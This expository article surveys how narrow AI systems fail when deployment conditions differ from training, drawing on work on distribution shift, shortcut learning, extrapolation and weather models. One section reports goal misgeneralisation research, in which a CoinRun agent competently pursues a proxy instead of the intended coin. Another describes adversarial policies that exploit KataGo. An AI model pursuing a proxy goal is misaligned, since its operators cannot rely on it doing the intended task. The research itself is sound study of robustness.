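# How Narrow AI Systems Act and Adapt When Conditions Differ from Their Training

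## Narrow systems, training conditions and kinds of change

Developers build and train a narrow AI system for one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. A narrow system can still be complex. Self-driving software is narrow because it only drives, but to get a car through a city it has to track cyclists, read signs and plan a path. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which deals with general-purpose AI, excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems.

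*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published monograph, instead distinguishes narrow from adaptive systems by how many settings a human must choose by hand. In this view, narrow systems have many such settings, adaptive systems would have none, and making a model larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk concedes that no system without such settings exists today. The definition by task is easier to apply, since anyone can check what a system is for, but Kriuk's draws attention to who adapts the system when circumstances change.

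Circumstances change while the task stays the same, as when a hospital replaces its scanners, a disease becomes rarer or roadworks close a lane. How a narrow system behaves then depends on how it acquired its behaviour.

### From examples to a fixed rule

To build a program that finds breast cancer in mammograms, a developer collects old mammograms and pairs each image, x, with the correct answer, y, which is whether doctors later found cancer. The model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs each image through the formula, measures how far the result is from y, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer stops training and keeps the current parameters. The model is now a fixed rule for turning an input into an output, so the same image always yields the same score. Engineers call a model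 locked if its parameters do not change while it is in use.

Systems that act often learn by trial and error instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its parameters to favour the actions that earned more reward. The result is again a rule, called a policy, that maps the system's observations to actions.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe the aim of this procedure as a system that reproduces the known answers, in the hope that it will also predict well for new inputs. To test this, evaluators keep back some of the examples, called the holdout set, and score the finished model on them. The test can reveal that a model has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot show whether the model will still work when the world changes,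 because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the evaluation mirrors the training and reuses the same data pipelines. The held-out mammograms typically come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training ones.

The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of situations from which the training examples came. Write it as P_train(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with correct answer y. A holdout score estimates the model's average error over that distribution, and with enough held-out examples the estimate is a good one. Users care about a different average, the one over the conditions they will meet, P_deploy(x, y). A good test score supports a forecast of good performance in use only if the two distributions are the same. Distribution shift is the failure of that condition:

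P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

Google's mammography system performed well in a retrospective test but needed recalibration in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the retrospective test, which used 115,973 mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. The system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it correctly passed, was 94.3%, against the reader's 95.2%, within the margin the researchers had set in advance. They then ran the same model on the same task at 12 sites, on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence care. They found a distribution shift large enough that the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, needed recalibration.

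### What can change

The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of programs that estimate what a student knows, sorts shifts by which of four terms changes. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each outcome occurs, P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is for a given outcome.

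In covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for each input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and operators then use at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but dark, low-contrast images now make up most of the input. New equipment can have a similar effect. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme, and worked out the best threshold both for all devices together and for each one separately. They found that performance differed considerably between devices. The sample contained only 130 cancers, an average of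 43 per device, so the exact size of the differences in sensitivity is less certain than their existence.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, if a disease spreads, more scans come from sick patients, but sick patients' scans look the same as before.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes. A loan applicant with the same income, debt and occupation may be a good risk one year and a poor one the next, after the town's main employer closes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, since P(y | x) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. More sophisticated methods are not necessarily more robust. The same study cites work by Levin and colleagues on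 programs that detect students gaming their educational software, in which contemporary detectors had more trouble with newer data than classic decision trees did.

Deployment can also introduce new classes, which have no examples in the training data (P_train(y) = 0 but P_deploy(y) > 0). Usage differs, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives this case as an example of label shift, but the practical problem is distinct. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of answers, so if the right answer is not on the list, every answer it can give is wrong. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-lesion imaging, describes a 2019 international challenge in which the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses, so that common ones do not dominate) of 82.0% on familiar data and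 58.8% on a dataset closer to the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult, but image artefacts also contributed, and the 23-point fall reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

### When the system acts

A system that acts has more ways to meet a changed world, because its outputs affect its next inputs. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into the state of the world s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r:

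p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Any of the factors can change. Only p(s′ | s, a), the way the world responds to an action, has no counterpart in a pure classifier. It changes when a car brakes exactly as it did in training, from the same speed and distance, but slides further because the road is icy. A fogged camera changes p(o | s), and a different starting position changes p(s). The factor for the action can change even if the learned parameters don't, for instance when engineers run the software at lower numerical precision on a cheaper chip.

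Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a change in the process that generates the data, rather than in how the data look. In their example, obstacles on a grid move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, so the scene keeps changing without a shift. A shift occurs if the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time. A shift can also leave the observations looking normal. Suppose a robot starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera now mirrors the image. The camera still shows "left" in 70% of starts, although every image is now wrong. Observations alone may not reveal the change until the robot moves and its movements appear mirrored.

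These distinctions affect how much to trust a claim that a system is robust, meaning that it still performs acceptably when conditions change, without being modified. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results and ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds. The ranking of methods depended on which factor changed, and no method was best for every factor. Evidence that a robot copes with odd lighting is therefore not evidence that it can cope with ice.

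### A detector in two populations

Label shift can do a lot of damage with no visible fault in the system. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% receives 10,000 cases, of which 10% are positive. It flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 450 of the 9,000 negatives. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 900 out of 1,350, or 67%.

Now move the same detector to a population in which 1% of cases are positive. Among 10,000 cases there are 100 positives, of which it flags 90, and 9,900 negatives, of which it flags 495. Only 90 of 585 alarms are correct. Precision has dropped to 15%. In general:

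precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The detector treats each positive and each negative case exactly as before. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to just under 95%, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The loss comes from the lower starting odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, while starting odds of 1 to 99 become only 2 to 11.

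Medical researchers meet this problem regularly, because they often test on collections with similar numbers of sick and healthy patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of AI for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, calls it the "prevalence trap". Fewer than 1% of people in a general screening programme have the condition, and the review warns that an algorithm with 90% specificity will produce ten false positives for every true one. That ratio holds if prevalence is about 1% and the algorithm misses almost nobody with the condition. At half that prevalence, the ratio is roughly twenty to one.

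Anyone who knows the new prevalence can make the correction with simple arithmetic, and *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* recommends that researchers recompute predictive values for their target population. It says that sensitivity and specificity "may" remain stable. The caution is justified because a population with less disease may also have disease at an earlier stage, which is harder to detect. In that case P(x | y) has also changed, and the detector will miss a larger share of cases.

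### Shifts that do no harm

A shift in conditions does not always cause failure. The effect depends on whether the changed features are relevant to the task and whether the system's rule depends on them. If a new scanner tints every slide slightly blue, a classifier that relies on cell shape will classify the slides as before, but one that relies on colour, as some do, may misclassify them with high confidence.

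Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, measured both outcomes with a single model. The model had been trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. They fixed its parameters and used it only to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and two others, each with a different scanner, served as the new conditions. By two common measures of distance, images from the new hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as reference images differed among themselves. At one new hospital, the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25. At the other it rose by 0.03 to 0.05. Yet on a third measure, images from the hospital where the model did well differed more from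 the reference, at about 270 times the baseline compared with 130 for the other hospital. The model had not been trained on images from any of the five hospitals, so the experiment compares familiar working conditions with new ones, not training data with new data. It still shows that the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model's performance.

Theory is consistent with this. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove that when developers train a model in the standard way, by minimising average error on the examples, its excess error in a new environment is at most

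L · d(P_train, P_deploy) + a remainder

where d is the distance between the two distributions and L limits how sharply the error can respond to a change in the data. They also construct a case in which the error really does grow in proportion to the distance, so no better general guarantee of this form is available. But the formula gives a ceiling. Below it, a large shift may cost a great deal or nothing.

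The cause of a shift matters as well as its size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares the data. If the average age in a customer database drops, younger people may have signed up, or a broken import may have replaced missing ages with zero. The model's rule may still hold for younger customers, but if the import is broken, the model is working from false inputs, and the import needs repair rather than the model. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of a model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

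### Acting alone and changing alone

A locked driving system can steer, brake and change lanes without supervision, so it has autonomy of action. It has no autonomy of revision, the ability to change its own behaviour without a human making the change. However often it fails at the same junction, its rule stays the same until its developers replace it. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) describes such a vehicle as one that "executes a frozen policy and revises nothing".

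## Why learned behaviour fails outside its training conditions

When a locked system fails in new conditions, it is applying a rule it learned in training. Explaining the failure requires knowing why training produced that rule and what the rule outputs for inputs that the training examples did not cover.

Engineers often call the general problem brittleness. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, defined it as an algorithm's inability to generalise or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions. One of her examples is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a tractor-trailer. The truck was backing up slowly and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse. Cummings attributed such failures to a lack of "top-down reasoning", the use of experience and expectation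 to fill in missing information. Her account describes what the systems of the time lacked, but it does not explain why a model with a good test score does badly on inputs only slightly different from the test. Researchers have found several mechanisms that cause this, and they can operate together.

### Many rules fit the same data

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the parameters' starting values, determine which one it returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underspecification is a major cause of failure in use.

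Epidemic forecasting shows how models that fit the same data can make very different predictions. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A model with β = 1.1 and D = 1 and another with β = 0.2 and D = 10 both give growth of 0.1 per day, so they match the early counts equally well. In a city of a million people, however, the first epidemic peaks at about 4,300 people infected at once and the second at about 153,000. More counts from the same early weeks would not distinguish the models, so epidemiologists need other evidence, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

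D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in large neural networks, which have millions of parameters instead of two. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a buyer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. The fall in average accuracy could have many causes, but the spread between copies points to underspecification, because the copies had the same data and design and nearly the same ordinary test score. A larger model with much broader training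 did better on both tests but still showed the effect. Its copies varied by 1.9 points when the researchers reduced the contrast of the images, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

The same paper reports on ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave equally trustworthy probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but one copy's were clearly more trustworthy than the other's on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

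*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports a similar result from a different method. The experiment started with one trained network that had a memory and gradually changed its parameters while preserving its performance. The original and three altered networks all scored at least 0.99 on familiar inputs, which were brief pulses, but they failed in different ways when the pulses changed. Stronger pulses harmed only one of the altered networks. As pulses became rarer, another altered network, whose memory faded sooner, was the first to get worse.

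Underspecification can also matter without any distribution shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a finite training set may contain few examples of a rare input, so a model can fail on it even if the training distribution included it.

### Shortcuts

When rules perform equally well in training, the choice between them is arbitrary, but sometimes training reliably favours a rule that will fail in other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same distribution, but fails on data that differ systematically from both.

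"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and once location no longer indicated the answer, it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended feature. The network's design also contributed, because a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

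Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

Ordinary training favours the cues that best predict the label in the training data, even if they fail elsewhere. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The background, grass or sand, matches the label in 95% of the training photographs. The animal's shape, as measured by the network, gives the right answer in 90%, and would do so anywhere. Over 1,000 training photographs, the background rule makes 50 errors and the shape rule makes 100, so training that minimises errors selects the background rule. The model also scores 95% on held-out photographs from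 the same collection, which seems to confirm the choice. The operator then moves the system to a region where the background matches the label only 5% of the time. It now classifies 50 of 1,000 photographs correctly, while the shape rule would have classified 900 correctly.

A system that combines the two features still fails after the reversal. If the features err independently, the training odds are 171 to 1 that they are right when they agree, and 19 to 9 that the background is right when they disagree. The best rule for the training conditions therefore always follows the background, and shape affects only its confidence. After the reversal, the features agree on 140 of every 1,000 photographs. The system reports more than 99% confidence on those 140 but classifies only 45 correctly.

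Training examples in which the cue does not match the label would help. If 6% of the training photographs came from the reversed conditions, the background rule's accuracy would drop to 89.6%, below that of the shape rule, and the model would learn shape instead. Retraining with another seed would not help, because every copy would still learn the background rule. For that reason, D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model had to use them to get the best possible test score.

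Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that bigger datasets do not make shortcuts disappear. A better training score does not eliminate them either. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) describes a network that should have used a yes-or-no flag but instead relied on the size of the input values. Its average error was 6.2 on familiar data and 11,817 on unfamiliar data. Another version had the lowest training error in the comparison, 1.8, and the highest error on unfamiliar data, 11,916.

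### What networks output far from their data

Any rule a system learns in training also produces answers for inputs far from the training examples. Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the network keeps applying their formulas however far an input is from the training examples.

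Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this means for a classifier. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Beyond some point the input stays in a single region, where the score for class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

with v_k and a_k fixed. The gap between the two highest scores then grows in proportion to α. The softmax, the formula that converts scores into probabilities, responds exponentially to that gap. With two classes and a gap g, the leading class receives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), which is 73% for a gap of 1, 99.3% for a gap of 5 and 99.995% for a gap of 10. Confidence therefore approaches certainty as the input moves away from everything the network trained on.

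The proof assumes that no two classes share a v_k in a region, which is true of practically any trained network. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues note, their theorem does not directly apply to images. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding a class of a suitable form prevents the problem, because that class dominates the original ones far from the data.

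Experiments on realistic images and text gave almost the opposite result. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on less and less familiar inputs, including blurred faces, sketches of objects and product reviews by different users. The predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in training, so with ten equally common classes the output drifts towards 10% for each. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average of the target values in training.

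Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Training fits the weights to patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants increasingly determine the output. When the researchers calculated the output from the constants alone, it closely matched the best constant answer.

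Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this drift towards a constant output. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals and moved its output away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but gave higher ages when speckled noise was added. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a shortcut that would have overridden the drift.

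The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues' finding applies to inputs that are extreme in size, such as a sensor reading with no upper limit fed to a plain ReLU network. Kang and colleagues' finding applies to inputs of ordinary size but unfamiliar content, such as a sketch shown to a classifier of photographs.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) also treats both results as correct in their own settings. It limits the claim of runaway outputs to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. It adds that softmax outputs cannot diverge, which is true of the probabilities because they cannot exceed 1. But the scores used to compute those probabilities can grow without limit, and that growth produces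 the false certainty in Hein and colleagues' proof. Normalisation does not fully explain the drift either, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without it.

Rocha and colleagues use the function x² to show how error can grow outside the training range. They trained networks on values of x between −3 and 3, where the fit was almost exact. Above x = 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 when the answer is 36. A network with a smoother kind of unit, common in current language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the answer is 40,000. On |x|, by contrast, a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error, because the function consists of two straight lines and the training range contains part of each. Few processes of practical interest have this form. Rocha and colleagues conclude that reliable extrapolation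 requires a network that can represent the underlying process exactly and data that determine which version of that process is correct.

Engineers can at least prevent outputs from growing without limit. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an idealised, infinitely wide network within a limit for any input. Without that layer, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. Ordinary networks behaved the same way in their small experiments. Such a limit is useful if, say, the output is a voltage for a robot arm and the light reaching its camera is brighter than in training. But a bounded output can still be wrong. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the predictions of transformers, the type of network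 behind language models, level off at fixed values once inputs leave the training range, whatever the true answer is. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in one respect than a number that is obviously too large, because it arouses less suspicion.

Developers also influence which constant a network's outputs drift towards. Kang and colleagues set a task with ten classes that gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The outputs of a network trained to predict these scores drift towards −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier, which had never learned to decline, kept naming a class.

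### How one error leads to others

When a system acts, its outputs affect its next inputs. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should evaluate the whole robot as it operates over time, not only the accuracy of its learned components on independent test inputs.

A program that learned to steer from recordings of a skilled driver might make a mistake in one step out of 1,000 when the car is where the driver usually kept it. A mistake moves the car off-centre, to a position that the recordings barely cover, where another mistake is more likely. That second mistake may take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

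In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how many mistakes this can cause. Let ε be the program's average error rate per step in situations the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes don't affect later inputs, the expected number of mistakes is εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1.

In the worst case, the program never recovers from its first mistake and every later step is a mistake as well. The chance that it makes a first mistake at some point is at most εT, and the cost is at most T steps, so

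expected mistakes ≤ εT × T = εT²

With the same numbers, the bound is 10 mistakes, a hundred times as many. A program would reach it only if its errors followed an unlucky pattern, with a 10% chance of failure at the first step and none afterwards, which still averages 0.001 per step. If the risk is spread evenly over the journey, a program that never recovers makes about 5 mistakes on average.

How the bound grows matters more than its exact size. Doubling the length of the task doubles εT but quadruples εT². Recovery makes a large difference too. If the program always returned to familiar positions within five steps, the expected number of mistakes would be at most about 0.5. The quadratic bound is thus a reason for caution about systems that have never practised recovery, but it does not mean that every small error will end in disaster.

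### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The steering program loses its competence as it leaves familiar positions. A system can also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first problem a failure of capability generalisation and the second goal misgeneralisation. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous because a competent system can bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes accidents.

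Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

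Collecting the coin and going right earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward could not favour one behaviour over the other. The 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the levels, the agent went for it much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins collected somewhat more of them than an agent that could not see the coin, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

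A further test made the end wall passable to find out whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

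Langosco and colleagues give a program's "goal" a statistical meaning by comparing two explanations of its moves. The moves could come from an agent that pursues some reward, or from a device with fixed or random responses to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward and the agent explanation fits its moves better. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of agency to a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and under 7% to one that wandered after an unfamiliar start. The definition concerns only behaviour, not inner wishes. The researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical for complex environments.

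Later work reproduced the main result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found the same behaviour in CoinRun, but also found that an agent could handle coins anywhere in a level if its training coins had been spread over the rightmost 20%. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent again failed to pursue the coin, but a second agent that kept learning on the new levels, without any information about reward, did pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested other small environments, including mazes with cheese in a corner, and again found capable policies pursuing the wrong goal. It proposes training that minimises the worst-case regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best it could have earned. An agent that only runs right has a large regret on a level with the coin in an unusual place, so such a level weighs heavily in training even if it is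 rare.

### Superhuman Go programs and unusual positions

The researchers chose the new conditions in these experiments, but in a contest an opponent can search for them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The attacking program's most effective strategy leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then captures. The rules and aim of the game are unchanged, and KataGo still plays to win, so the failure is a loss of competence in a narrow set of positions.

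The attack beat KataGo even when the program calculated more, making up to 10 million visits per move (a visit is one step in its search through possible continuations). One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. The strategy's success against several programs suggests that their weakness has a common cause. A weakness that came from the accidents of one training run, as in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with seeds, would probably vary more from program to program.

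KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adversarial training, adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. The researchers trained their attacker further against the December 2023 version, and it won 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attacker and another. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move.

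Both figures are below the original attack's win rate against an undefended KataGo, so the repairs had some effect. The researchers think the repairs may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The new attacker won with a larger, more oblong ring than the original attacker's, so the additional training seems to have taught KataGo more about particular rings than about rings in general. Human players, by contrast, find all these positions easy to handle.

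## Weather forecasting as a test of extrapolation

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether a narrow AI system can extrapolate, that is, give useful answers beyond the range of its training data. Heat, cold and wind break records at many places on Earth every year, so researchers do not have to search for unfamiliar conditions, as they did to find positions that would beat KataGo. Forecasters also find out within days what happened.

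An AI weather model has a single task, which is to predict the state of the global atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead from its current state. It repeats this step on its own output to forecast up to about ten days ahead. Most learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, typically from the years 1979 to the late 2010s. They run at least 10,000 times faster than conventional models and are often more accurate on average.

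Conventional models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that these equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record, so a conventional model can serve as a control for an AI model. If both models forecast a record badly, the event may have been hard to predict. If only the AI model does, a lack of similar training examples is a plausible cause. One weakness of this test is that AI weather models learn from the whole globe, so a local record may still resemble their training examples. For example, a temperature that would break London's record is ordinary in Seville.

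### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this weakness in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing extreme events from the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From one training set they deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three of five categories, and 25% of the data. For a control set, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

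The models that had strong storms in their training data forecast the intensification fairly well, although their storms were somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the models without them, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980. If a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, predicting a Category 3 storm instead of the Category 5 that was coming. Nothing in their output indicated a problem, and they forecast global weather and the storms' paths about as well as the other versions, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the failure.

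The reduced training set still contained very low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that condensing water vapour releases, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The model did benefit from strong tropical storms in another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed such storms from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model predicted intensification for every test storm in the affected ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. Hassanzadeh said in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the group reached the same conclusion from the unprecedented rainfall over Dubai in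 2024.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance between wind and pressure around a cyclone. Neither the full model nor the reduced one reproduced it within about 200 km of the centre. The full model still forecast the strong storms, so the missing examples, rather than this physical error, explain the reduced model's failure.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The experiment covered one model and one type of event. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three already trained AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind. It compared them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A record was a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar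 month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid cell at each time counted separately.

The AI models mostly beat HRES over all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). Van Velthoven and colleagues later reran the comparison on a coarser grid. When each model's two-day forecasts are scored against its own reference data, as Zhang and colleagues did, the rerun gives GraphCast and HRES nearly the same typical temperature error over all cases, 0.98 °C and 0.96 °C. On heat records, GraphCast's error is 1.42 °C and that of HRES is 0.87 °C.

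Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models predicted too few records, and that their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models behaved as if they had a "(soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in training. HRES showed much less of this behavior. The pattern held in both 2018 and 2020, and across seasons and climate zones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

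### Why a single number understates extremes

Three studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. Their main objection is that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time. Developers train them to minimise squared error, and the value that does so is the average of the outcomes still possible, which is rarely extreme.

Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. About 16% of such days break the record, with an average temperature of 41.1 °C, so on those days the forecast is 3.1 °C too low. On the 2% of days above 42 °C, it is 4.7 °C too low. The error grows with the margin of the record even though the forecast is the best possible and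 has no upper limit. In a supplement, Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for given forecast information, selecting more extreme outcomes never reduces the underprediction.

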